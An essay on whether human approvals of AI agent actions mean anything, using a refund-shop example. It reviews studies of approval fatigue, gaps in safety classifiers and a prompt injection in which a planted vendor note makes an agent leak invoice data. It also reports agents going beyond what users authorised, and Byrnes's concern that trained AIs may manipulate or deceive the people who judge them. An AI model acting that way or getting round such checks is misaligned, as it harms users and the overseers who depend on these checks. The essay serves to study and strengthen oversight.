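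Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of those 107 said they had become less careful over time. One in five approved requests by default, and a third skimmed them. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but noticed that the requests kept looking alike and "stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

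Of the respondents, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, although the catch rate came from different people, and the respondents had volunteered for a survey on the subject. Respondents may also read selectively, since 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. This would be a sensible use of limited attention if the prompts clearly identified those requests.

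Approval prompts often don't give people enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both). A typical prompt shows a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which even an attentive reviewer can't judge from the prompt.

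These reports show that fatigue and poor prompts make each other worse. Someone who gets dozens of prompts they can't assess learns that reading them is pointless, and turns them off. The reports cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely file a public complaint about a dangerous command they noticed and refused. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

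Someone can also read a prompt properly and still make the wrong decision because the machine has already suggested an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar finding that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

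The refund shop's screen encourages this bias. The clerk sees "€84.00, arrived broken" before opening the photographs, and agreeing takes one click while disagreeing means working out another amount. Even a well-rested clerk on the first claim of the day could look at an ambiguous photograph and see the damage the model has just described, so more rest or fewer claims would not fix the problem.

Fatigue and obscure prompts cannot fully explain the approvals recorded in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Most of them approved a fairly harmless call to the airport to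 confirm a flight, but the figure is still 32% without it. Reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass were each approved by about a third.

Some of these approvals may be real decisions in a sense, rather than mistakes, since a person who never asked for travel insurance might be glad to be offered it. But an auditor who treated each approval as evidence that the assistant stayed within its instructions would reach the wrong conclusion.

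### Whether written reasons can be trusted

The entry for claim C-77120 has an empty reason field, and an obvious improvement would be to require clerks to fill it in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for both agreeing and disagreeing with the machine, and auditing a sample of the agreements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

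There seems to be no direct study of whether the reasons people type into approval logs match the reasons they acted on. The nearest evidence comes from comparing what reviewers say about their checking with what they did, and it is mixed.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it, so an auditor could have learned almost nothing about whether the code was correct from a log entry reading "confident this is correct".

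Participants were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. On average, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since one person's 4 could mean the same as another's 3. An auditor might therefore learn something if clerk-14 reported checking one claim less thoroughly than usual. But these participants had no reason to lie, whereas a clerk whose manager reads the log does and would soon learn to enter 5 every time.

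Time spent on a task was a stronger signal. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is presumably time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how well duration reveals careful reading. The shop's log does not record duration.

Stated intentions do not predict decisions very well either. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants whether, for certain actions, the assistant should act freely, ask first or never act. One group also set standing rules. In 56 cases, a participant in that group had answered "never" to an unrequested action but had a rule that sent the action to them for approval. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but an auditor who relied on the first answer would have been wrong about the second almost half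 the time. Salerno and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study of code review that also found a difference between what reviewers said they intended and what they did.

Written reasons are still useful, but these problems suggest treating them as claims to check rather than as records of what the clerk was thinking. An auditor can check "Base cracked, second photograph" by opening the photograph, whereas "Looks fine" gives the auditor nothing specific to check. The clerk may have added the reason about the base as an afterthought or copied it from the model's own summary, but if it is accurate, the refund has at least some support.

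The shop could test the clerks' reasons by blanking the photograph panel for a few claims. If clerks still wrote that the photographs showed damage, their reasons would not be coming from the photographs. Writing 30,000 reasons at fifteen seconds each would also take 125 hours a month, more than the 83 hours the clicks take. Clerks under that pressure would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

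### Fewer decisions, better prompts or an automated check

One response is to ask people less often and about larger things. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests this might work, and the shop could spend the same thirty seconds on one look at the whole claim instead of three ten-second clicks. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of what actually changed, and only the user can make them permanent. It still interrupts the user for actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a password file.

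In a test of the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent detected and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it treated the changes as part of the job, and the system held them for the user to accept or reject. This is much better than the user finding out afterwards, but it leaves the hardest cases to a person reading a summary at the end of a session, when they may be keen to finish.

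Standing rules also reduce the number of decisions, but they backfired in Yan's experiment. Participants who set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for others, but they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who decided on every action. Most of their rules, 114 out of 140, were set to "ask". When the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, and they felt no less in control than anyone else. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already made the risky decisions, but the reason isn't clear.

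There is stronger evidence that better prompts help, at least for one-off decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with one that spelled out the consequences. Li and colleagues let users limit a permission, for example to one folder, whereas ordinary prompts offer only "Allow" or "Always Allow" for a whole tool. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with the limited options and 13.3% with the ordinary ones. The limited permissions covered 41.9% of later actions without a new prompt, and the software asked again when the agent tried something they didn't cover. Limited permissions also make better entries in an audit trail, because they record what the person agreed to.

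To counter automation bias, a system can make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that this reduces overreliance, but that people like and trust such designs less. If the clerk in the refund shop had to enter an amount before seeing the model's €84, the log would contain two separate answers. A match would be some evidence that the clerk had looked at the claim, because someone who hadn't would rarely enter the same amount, unless €84 were simply the price of the lamp. Entering an amount would take longer than clicking, and clerks would probably complain.

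Claude Code has taken the remaining option, which is to let software make most of the small decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews many of the actions that the user would otherwise have seen. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

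The tester study suggests that this is a large improvement on inattentive clicking, but the classifier's 89% is for clearly dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. A careless approval can therefore do harm a second time, when the classifier uses it as evidence of consent. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It has since strengthened the classifier.

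Outside tests of earlier versions found other gaps. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and the classifier let some overreaching actions through. Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions from working developers, in which agents went beyond what the user had authorised 291 times, and auto mode stopped 6 of these violations. It assessed whether an action was dangerous in itself, so it allowed an agent to delete a folder in one project when the user had only approved work in another. Li and colleagues' own tool stopped 278, but they had defined a violation in the terms that their tool uses. They accept that the two do different jobs.

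Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people should keep making these decisions despite the fatigue. One reason they give is that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a second model in the same way. Another is that 15 of the 21 commercial systems they examined in April 2026 asked users for approval during a run, and none relied on a model alone. That second argument is weaker now, because Claude Code, one of their examples, now turns to the user mainly as a fallback. Their better argument is that only the user knows some of the relevant information. For example, a classifier cannot tell from a refund claim that the shop's owner wants to be generous to this customer, unless somebody has written that down.

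Automating most approvals leaves fewer human decisions in the audit trail, but it can give people time to judge the cases they still review. Suppose the refund shop let a classifier pass 9,500 claims a month and sent the other 500 to clerks. In the 83 hours they now spend clicking, clerks could spend about ten minutes on each claim, enough to open the photographs and write a reason that an auditor could check. The shop could no longer state that a person had approved every refund, and the auditor would depend on the classifier for the other 9,500. But the shop could measure how many errors the classifier misses by running the same version on old claims with known mistakes. It can't test clerk-14's approvals this way because it can't recreate the morning when the clerk made them.

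## Why approving every step is not approving the outcome

One approval is weak evidence, but an agent on a long task may ask for twenty, and each gives the reviewer another chance to notice a problem. Suppose something is wrong and every prompt shows it. If each review catches the problem with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n reviews catches it is:

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

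If each review independently has the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance of at least one catch in 20 reviews is about 95%. The reviewer would also interrupt some harmless work. At a 3% rejection rate for harmless steps, about 46% of harmless 20-step runs would contain at least one rejection, though most of these would cause only a short delay.

On these assumptions, approval at every step would be strong evidence that a run was harmless. All 20 reviews would end in approval in 5.4% of the runs with a problem and 54.4% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.10. That would cut a 1% risk to 0.1%, about as much as the classifier's verdict did in the tester study. An organisation could therefore fairly object if someone dismissed its whole audit trail because a single approval is weak evidence.

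### Twenty reviews by the same person

The reviews are not independent if one person makes them all. Someone who has stopped reading by the fifth prompt has probably not started again by the sixth. The tester study can't show how strong this effect is, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An average catch rate of 13.6% could come from very different groups of reviewers:

| Who the reviewers are | Caught in one review | Caught in 20 reviews |
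|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 13.6% chance each time | 13.6% | 95% |
| Half have a 27.2% chance each time, half never look | 13.6% | 50% |
| 13.6% of people always catch it, the rest never do | 13.6% | 13.6% |

In the last row, 19 of the 20 reviews add nothing. Real reviewers are presumably somewhere in between. Fatigue lowers the figure further. At the 5% catch rate testers had late in a session, even 20 independent reviews would catch the problem only 64% of the time.

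Earlier answers also influence later ones. A refund clerk who has clicked to confirm "arrived broken" will probably treat the damage as settled at the next click, where only the amount seems open to question. Many problems are also visible at only one step. A wrong account number appears only on the payment screen, if at all, so the clerk has at most one chance to catch it, however many other clicks the log contains.

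### A forbidden outcome made of permitted steps

Some harms are not visible in any single step. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send "summary totals only" to the company's external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would disclose the invoice details the user wanted to withhold.

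A local violation is evident from the proposed action and its details, such as a transfer to a banned recipient. A cumulative violation is evident only when someone connects the action with earlier ones. If the approval prompt for report.csv looks the same whether the file holds totals or raw rows, reviewers who see only the prompt will approve both equally often, however careful they are. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and so do twenty such approvals together.

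Ordinary access control has the same gap, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026), because it checks each request in isolation against a fixed policy. An agent allowed to read a confidential document and send external messages can send the document's contents outside, because each step is permitted. Making the model harder to manipulate does not close the gap, since the permissions still allow the combination.

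This can also happen without an attacker. Suppose the refund shop's customer paid €120 for the lamp. Clerk-14 approves €84 for the cracked base, and a week later another clerk approves €60 for a missing shade on the same lamp. Both amounts are within the refund rules, but the shop has now paid back €144. Its log contains six genuine approvals, three for each claim, but nobody approved the total.

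### Showing the reviewer what came before

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers the history behind each request. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

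The conventional prompt briefly described the next action. A second interface added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of events. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence. It quoted the user's restriction and stated, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved recipient. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the rules.

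| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.60 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.48 |
| With chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.37 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.28 |

Approval through the conventional prompt would reduce a 1% risk to 0.60%, and approval through the ledger would reduce it to 0.28%. The share of questions about the requests that reviewers answered correctly also rose as they got more information, from 57.1% with the conventional prompt to 81.7% with the ledger.

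Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is less certain that organising them also helped. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task and the length of the workflow, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organising the facts may have had no effect. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they describe it as exploratory. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface, so a one-sentence statement of the consequence may be too brief for the hardest cases.

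These ratios probably overstate how well all four interfaces work. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and a clerk who sees one bad claim in a hundred would probably be less alert. The ledger also depends on its software working out the history correctly. In a separate test without human reviewers, that software flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 after the researchers removed its running record of earlier events. Automated checks that look at one step at a time therefore miss much the same violations as people who review one step at a time.

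If clerks reviewed the history at every click, taking 33.2 seconds each time, the shop's 30,000 monthly clicks would take 277 hours instead of 83. Reviewing each claim once as a whole would take 92 hours, only slightly more than the present three clicks per claim, and the clerk could see that the shop had already refunded €84 on the same lamp.

### The older argument for supervising steps

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have their own argument for supervising small steps. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, distinguishes between supervising outcomes, where a system is trained on how well its results turn out, and supervising process, where each step is judged on whether it is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment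 plan well, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

Ought gives two reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. Some tasks, such as making policy or forecasting decades ahead, provide hardly any outcome data to learn from. And for a capable system trained on outcomes, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the job. If people understood the role of every component, and had good arguments that each would fulfil its role, the system would be safe "by construction" and nobody would have to trust a final score.

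This requires more than a click at every step. The telescope's engineers relied on both the modules and a plan for fitting them together. Ought likewise wants people to divide a long task into short ones that make sense independently. It also allows the system to do the dividing, but treats that as another task to supervise. In the invoice example, the reviewer approved the pieces but never saw how they fitted together. A trail that followed Ought's argument would include a human decision about the plan.

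Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, doubts that supervising steps gives people as much control as it appears to. He addresses a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, rather than Ought's own version. In Karnofsky's version, the AI thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. People judge some of these proposals before anything happens, and each judgment adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal.

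Byrnes points out that every proposal comes from thinking that nobody sees. He wants "a plan, not a hope" for ensuring that the written steps are the only process that matters. Training also rewards whatever looks best to the person judging it. He expects the AI's explanations to become more elaborate over time and to turn into manipulation, or into outright falsehood where that person can't check them.

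Byrnes's objection about context applies most directly to approval logs. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To tell whether this is an excellent question or a waste of time, the person judging it would need to know a great deal about metallurgy and the design so far, and would have to pick the useful proposal out of thousands that look much like it. Byrnes thinks a proper check could take about as much work as redoing the project up to that point. Hossain and colleagues' results show this extra work on a small scale. In workflows of at most 12 steps, the median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the conventional prompt.

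Byrnes also expects such an AI to be bad at resolving its own uncertainty, because the person judging cannot tell whether it needs the information it asks for. He adds that it could not act for good reasons that people don't understand. He doubts that it could do anything significant under these restrictions. But he bases this on a particular view of how future AI will learn, which he says may not apply to language models, and he worries that he has missed good counterarguments.

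According to Byrnes, Karnofsky replied that a tendency to propose steps that look better than they are is not the kind that leads an AI to escape human control. Byrnes is inclined to agree. He also accepts that the method solves a narrower problem, because training never rewards the AI for a small, unnoticed grab for power that happened to improve its results.

In January 2025, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah described MONA, an experimental form of the idea meant for cases where people can't tell when an AI is behaving badly. In ordinary training, a reward at the end can reinforce all the steps that led to it, so an AI can learn a harmful strategy whose individual steps look harmless. MONA reinforces each step only according to how people judge it at the time, including where they expect it to lead. This removes one source of harmful combinations of steps, but it would not have stopped the invoice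 leak, which began with an attacker's note.

### Who decides where the system stops

The value of an approval also depends on who chose which steps need one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users had less control over this choice than the settings implied. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.

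At the other extreme, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered. But its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Michael and Roesner could not examine the internal workings of these products, and because the products change quickly, the findings apply only to the time of the study. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps on several plans, so users of those apps now at least know that software makes most of the decisions.

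*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several tool calls may carry out one decision that the user has already approved, so the system need not ask about each call. It proposes that users first authorise some limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within that permission, and makes a separate request if it needs more. This would give the auditor fewer and more meaningful decisions to examine. But somebody still has to judge whether each call is within the approval, and the email with report.csv would have appeared to be within it.

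Software can also calculate when to request a check. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. Its model compares the time a check takes with the time lost if a mistake is discovered later, when the user has to find and correct the first mistake and the agent has to redo everything after it. The model also uses an estimate of how likely the agent is to get each step right. In one five-step example, once the user has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

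In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents, sometimes with checks scheduled during the task and sometimes with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can be more convenient than one late check. However, the scheduling model optimises time and is based on the assumption that people can spot errors. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

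Under the model, all earlier steps also count as correct once the user has verified the current one. This is reasonable for a shopping cart, where the user can see the result of the earlier steps. In the invoice example, a reviewer who approved the ordinary-looking email would also count as having approved the copying of the raw rows, which they had never seen.

### When software selects the cases

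Some systems also select which cases a person sees, which can help reviewers find many more problems with the same effort. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by a program's estimate of the bias in each. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random 5%.

Even when selection works this well, harmed candidates are 11 times as common among the reviewed cases as among all decisions, so an auditor who generalised from the reviewed cases would greatly overestimate the problem. Nobody opened the files of the remaining 45% of harmed candidates, so an auditor who assumed that the reviewers had found every harmed candidate would overlook them.

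*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control how much such a system misses. An expert reviews every AI decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. If a random check finds an error, the threshold rises and the expert sees more cases. If the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. With γ at 5%, an error from a random check counts twenty times as much, because it represents on average twenty errors among the confident decisions.

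The aim is to keep the share of AI errors that nobody reviews close to a target α. The method guarantees this, on average, to within:

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ n

Here n is the expected number of errors, and η is a step size that controls how far the threshold moves. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are misleading, but it depends on the random checks, since the bound grows without limit as γ approaches zero. It also weakens when errors are rare. With γ and η both at 0.05, the bound is 8 percentage points for 500 errors but 80 points for 50 errors, which is too loose to be useful.

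A more serious limitation for human review is that Gibbs and colleagues assume the expert corrects every error they see. Suppose the refund model makes 500 wrong proposals and the method sends 450 of them to clerks, meeting a target of missing only 10%. If the clerks catch only 13.6% of those, they correct about 61, and 439 wrong refunds go out, or 88% of the total. The system could still report that it was meeting the target, because it records every error a clerk misses as a correct decision.

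A queue can determine which cases get reviewed, even if nobody intended it to. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated a separate AI auditor checking decisions about who gets limited resources. Under heavy load, the auditor reached far fewer cases but judged those it reached about as well as before. Reviewing the riskiest cases first, rather than in order of arrival, cut the share of biased decisions it missed from 43.8% to 20.8%, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.092). An organisation that examined only the completed reviews would see no decline in quality and might not realise how many cases were still waiting.

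Selection can also change how people judge the cases they see. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition. Perhaps some clinicians took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. A clerk might similarly assume that any claim on the screen is suspicious, or that the classifier has already dealt with the serious ones.

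An auditor therefore needs to know how each case reached the reviewer. If the shop's classifier passes 9,500 claims and sends its 500 most doubtful ones to clerks, the auditor can learn almost nothing about the 9,500 from the clerks' decisions. The shop could draw 100 of the 9,500 at random and have clerks check them properly. If the clerks made no mistakes and found no errors, the error rate among the 9,500 could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 280 wrong refunds a month.

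## Making the record match the action that was carried out

Suppose clerk-14 opened the photographs, compared them with the order and was right to approve €84. The shop still has to show that the payment it sent is the one the clerk approved. An entry of "approved" isn't enough, because the payment draft might have changed after the clerk approved it.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an entry that reads "Alice approved", which does not show which version of the work Alice saw, which route the software took afterwards, or which version of the policy applied. The paper attributes part of the problem to a change in who holds the login. When a programmer approved a change on GitHub, where people store and review code, the same person's login usually merged it, which tied the approval to the action. Now an agent may hold that login while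 a person approves the change on another screen, and the agent can merge it whether or not the approval arrives.

### Checking the approval just before the action

They propose checking the approval immediately before any action that nobody can undo. A small program called the commit adapter holds the only credential that permits the action, and uses it only if a stored approval matches the action. In the refund shop, the adapter would hold the bank password, so the rest of the refund software could not pay anyone without the adapter.

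Claim C-77120 would go through the design like this. When processing starts, a transaction manager fixes which version of the refund rules applies and which past decisions the software can see. These decisions are in a ledger, a list that programs can add to but not edit. A validator goes through the planned steps and works out where a person has to decide. When the claim reaches that point, the software assembles an evidence snapshot, say the photographs, the order and the proposed €84, and stores it along with the version of the screen that displayed it. The clerk approves, edits or rejects. The ledger gains a record that contains the decision, the clerk's identity, a reference to the snapshot and a fingerprint of the exact payment draft. The adapter then checks four conditions:

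- Path: the route the software actually took included a decision of the kind that route requires.
- Policy and ledger: the decision relied on the same version of the rules, and the same past decisions, that the manager fixed at the start.
- Artifact: the payment about to go out has the same fingerprint as the one in the approval.
- Reuse and automation: if an earlier decision or a rule stood in for a fresh human decision, it was valid for this case.

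Suppose a fault changes the draft to €114 after the click. The draft's fingerprint no longer matches the ledger, so the adapter blocks the payment and the claim goes back for review. If the clerk had changed the amount, the ledger would contain fingerprints of the old draft, the edit and the new draft, and the adapter would pay only the new one. The path condition covers a different fault. If the shop requires a supervisor to approve refunds over €100, even a genuine approval from a clerk does not count on that route.

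Unless the developer had given the fast lane its own bank password, the adapter would also have stopped it from paying 2,000 small claims without a click, because those payments had no record in the ledger. The auditor would no longer have to use timestamps to infer which approval belongs to which payment.

The guarantee depends on conditions that many systems don't meet. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the manager, validator, adapter and ledger are all honest, and an attacker who controls any one of them can defeat the scheme. They also assume that the agent can't access the credential. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in an environment that can access the user's login, so an agent could bypass the adapter. The snapshot also contains only what the policy requires. If clerk-14 phoned the customer before deciding, the snapshot would not include the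 call.

### Reusing a decision, or skipping it

The same design lets software reuse an earlier human decision if the policy version is the same, the new case exactly matches the old one once details such as line endings are standardized, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. The software then writes a new record that points back to the original decision. A reused decision can't serve as the source for another reuse. An auditor can therefore count fresh decisions separately from copies.

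An automation rule skips the person, so the policy has to state in advance which cases the rule covers, what checks run in place of a person, which failures those checks would miss, and how to reverse the result.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried both options on 271,035 public records of people reviewing 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 passages of machine translation for Wikipedia and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. They replayed the records, worked out which reviews the software would have skipped, and compared its decisions with what people had decided.

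| Work under review | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

The last column shows reuse and rules combined. The translation rule let a short passage skip review if it came from a low-risk source and passed checks on terminology and structure. It added about 8 percentage points to the share of reviews skipped, and in roughly 63% of those extra cases the translator had edited the text. Because every record included the rule behind it, the researchers could trace the added disagreement to this rule. The checks did not cover whether a translation read well. A keyword search found many edits that smoothed or reordered phrases, but it could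 not classify 86% of the disagreements.

Reusing decisions without any rule also did badly on translations, contradicting the translator in about a third of the reviews it skipped. One possible reason is that the software treated two cases as the same if the source passage, languages and policy version matched, without comparing the machine's drafts. Approval of one draft could therefore carry over to a different one. A shop that matched refund claims by product, type of damage and price would make a worse mistake, because after approving one claim for a broken lamp it would pay everyone who reported a broken lamp.

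A disagreement is not necessarily an error, since translators also edit passages that were good enough. The bigger limitation is that the records are old and come from other systems. They contain no proof of any reviewer's authority, so the researchers invented credentials to test that part. The researchers also did not compare the design with an approval system already in use. Their validator judged all 999 artificial plans correctly, and every stored artifact they could check matched its fingerprint. This shows that the software does what its designers intended, but it is still unknown whether a company that adopted it would carry out fewer unapproved actions.

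### Changes that the approved item does not show

A fingerprint of an approved file does not detect changes to the other files it reads. A deployment script, for example, may read a dozen files that determine what it does. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often such files change in 20 public code repositories. Of 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes), 542 altered a file that the approved run would read. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so checking its fingerprint would not have detected the change. These were ordinary edits, not attacks. Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file relies on others, and one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Without it, the share is still 43.6%.

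The obvious fix is to fingerprint every file the run reads. A standing approval would then lapse at about one commit in ten, which seems tolerable. However, somebody has to list the files, and Hossen found that agents do this inconsistently. Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, wrote 62 approval records that could cover a set of files, and they calculated the fingerprint correctly in 61. But for one cloud deployment, they chose five different sets of files in 16 runs. Two of those records covered none of the 42 files that described the cloud resources, and a reader could not have detected this from the records' form. Hossen recommends treating the agent's list as a proposal and checking it against another source, such as the deployment tool's own record of what it reads.

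The refund shop has a small version of this problem if its payment draft refers to "the customer's default account" and the account number is stored in another table. If somebody changes the number after the clerk approves the draft, the draft's fingerprint still matches, even though the refund will go to a different account.

Fingerprinting all the inputs would not establish what the action does. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but a trigger, an automatic rule inside the database, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. In another version, somebody blocks the vendor after the approval, but the approved command does not change. The bank transfer that went ahead after its reserve had gone was a failure of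 this second kind. The guarded-commit conditions would not have caught it unless the policy required checking the balance again.

The EffectMatch software requires the application to state beforehand which lasting changes it accepts. It then runs the command inside an open database transaction, where changes can still be undone, and lists the changes the command made. If the two lists match, the changes become permanent. Otherwise, EffectMatch undoes them all and saves the rejection so that later steps do not proceed as if the command had succeeded. It also checks that the approval still fits the current state of the task and that nobody has already used it.

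The researchers planted faults in 12 business tasks, for example by dropping a change or altering a value. EffectMatch stopped all 117 wrong results and let all 36 correct runs through. A more conventional control, which cancelled the work only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results. In a separate database test, a rule that inspects the command blocked all nine unapproved changes visible in the command, but none of the 27 faults that triggers introduced, because the command did not show them.

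These results are about as good as they could be, but the faults were of known kinds, and someone had to write down the correct outcome before each run. That is fairly easy for a refund, but it would be much harder for an agent told to tidy up a customer database. The method is also weaker for outside services. Once money has reached another bank, Zhang and colleagues' software can detect that something went wrong and hold back the next steps, but it can't recall the payment.

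### How a hash chain reveals later changes

All these checks rely on stored records, which somebody could edit afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version can show the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in euros, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as the previous fingerprint.

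| Entry | Refund | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint if the first refund were €48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €84 | 84 | 48 |
| 2 | €30 | 18 | 66 |
| 3 | €45 | 71 | 07 |

Suppose someone later changes the first refund from €84 to €48. An auditor who recalculates entry 1 gets 48, but the log contains 84. If the forger corrects that fingerprint as well, entry 2 no longer fits, because its 18 was calculated from 84. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every fingerprint down to the end. The chain is then consistent again, and only somebody who had kept the old final fingerprint, 71, would notice. (With the toy function, a forger could also search for other amounts that happen to end in 71. SHA-256 makes that search hopeless.)

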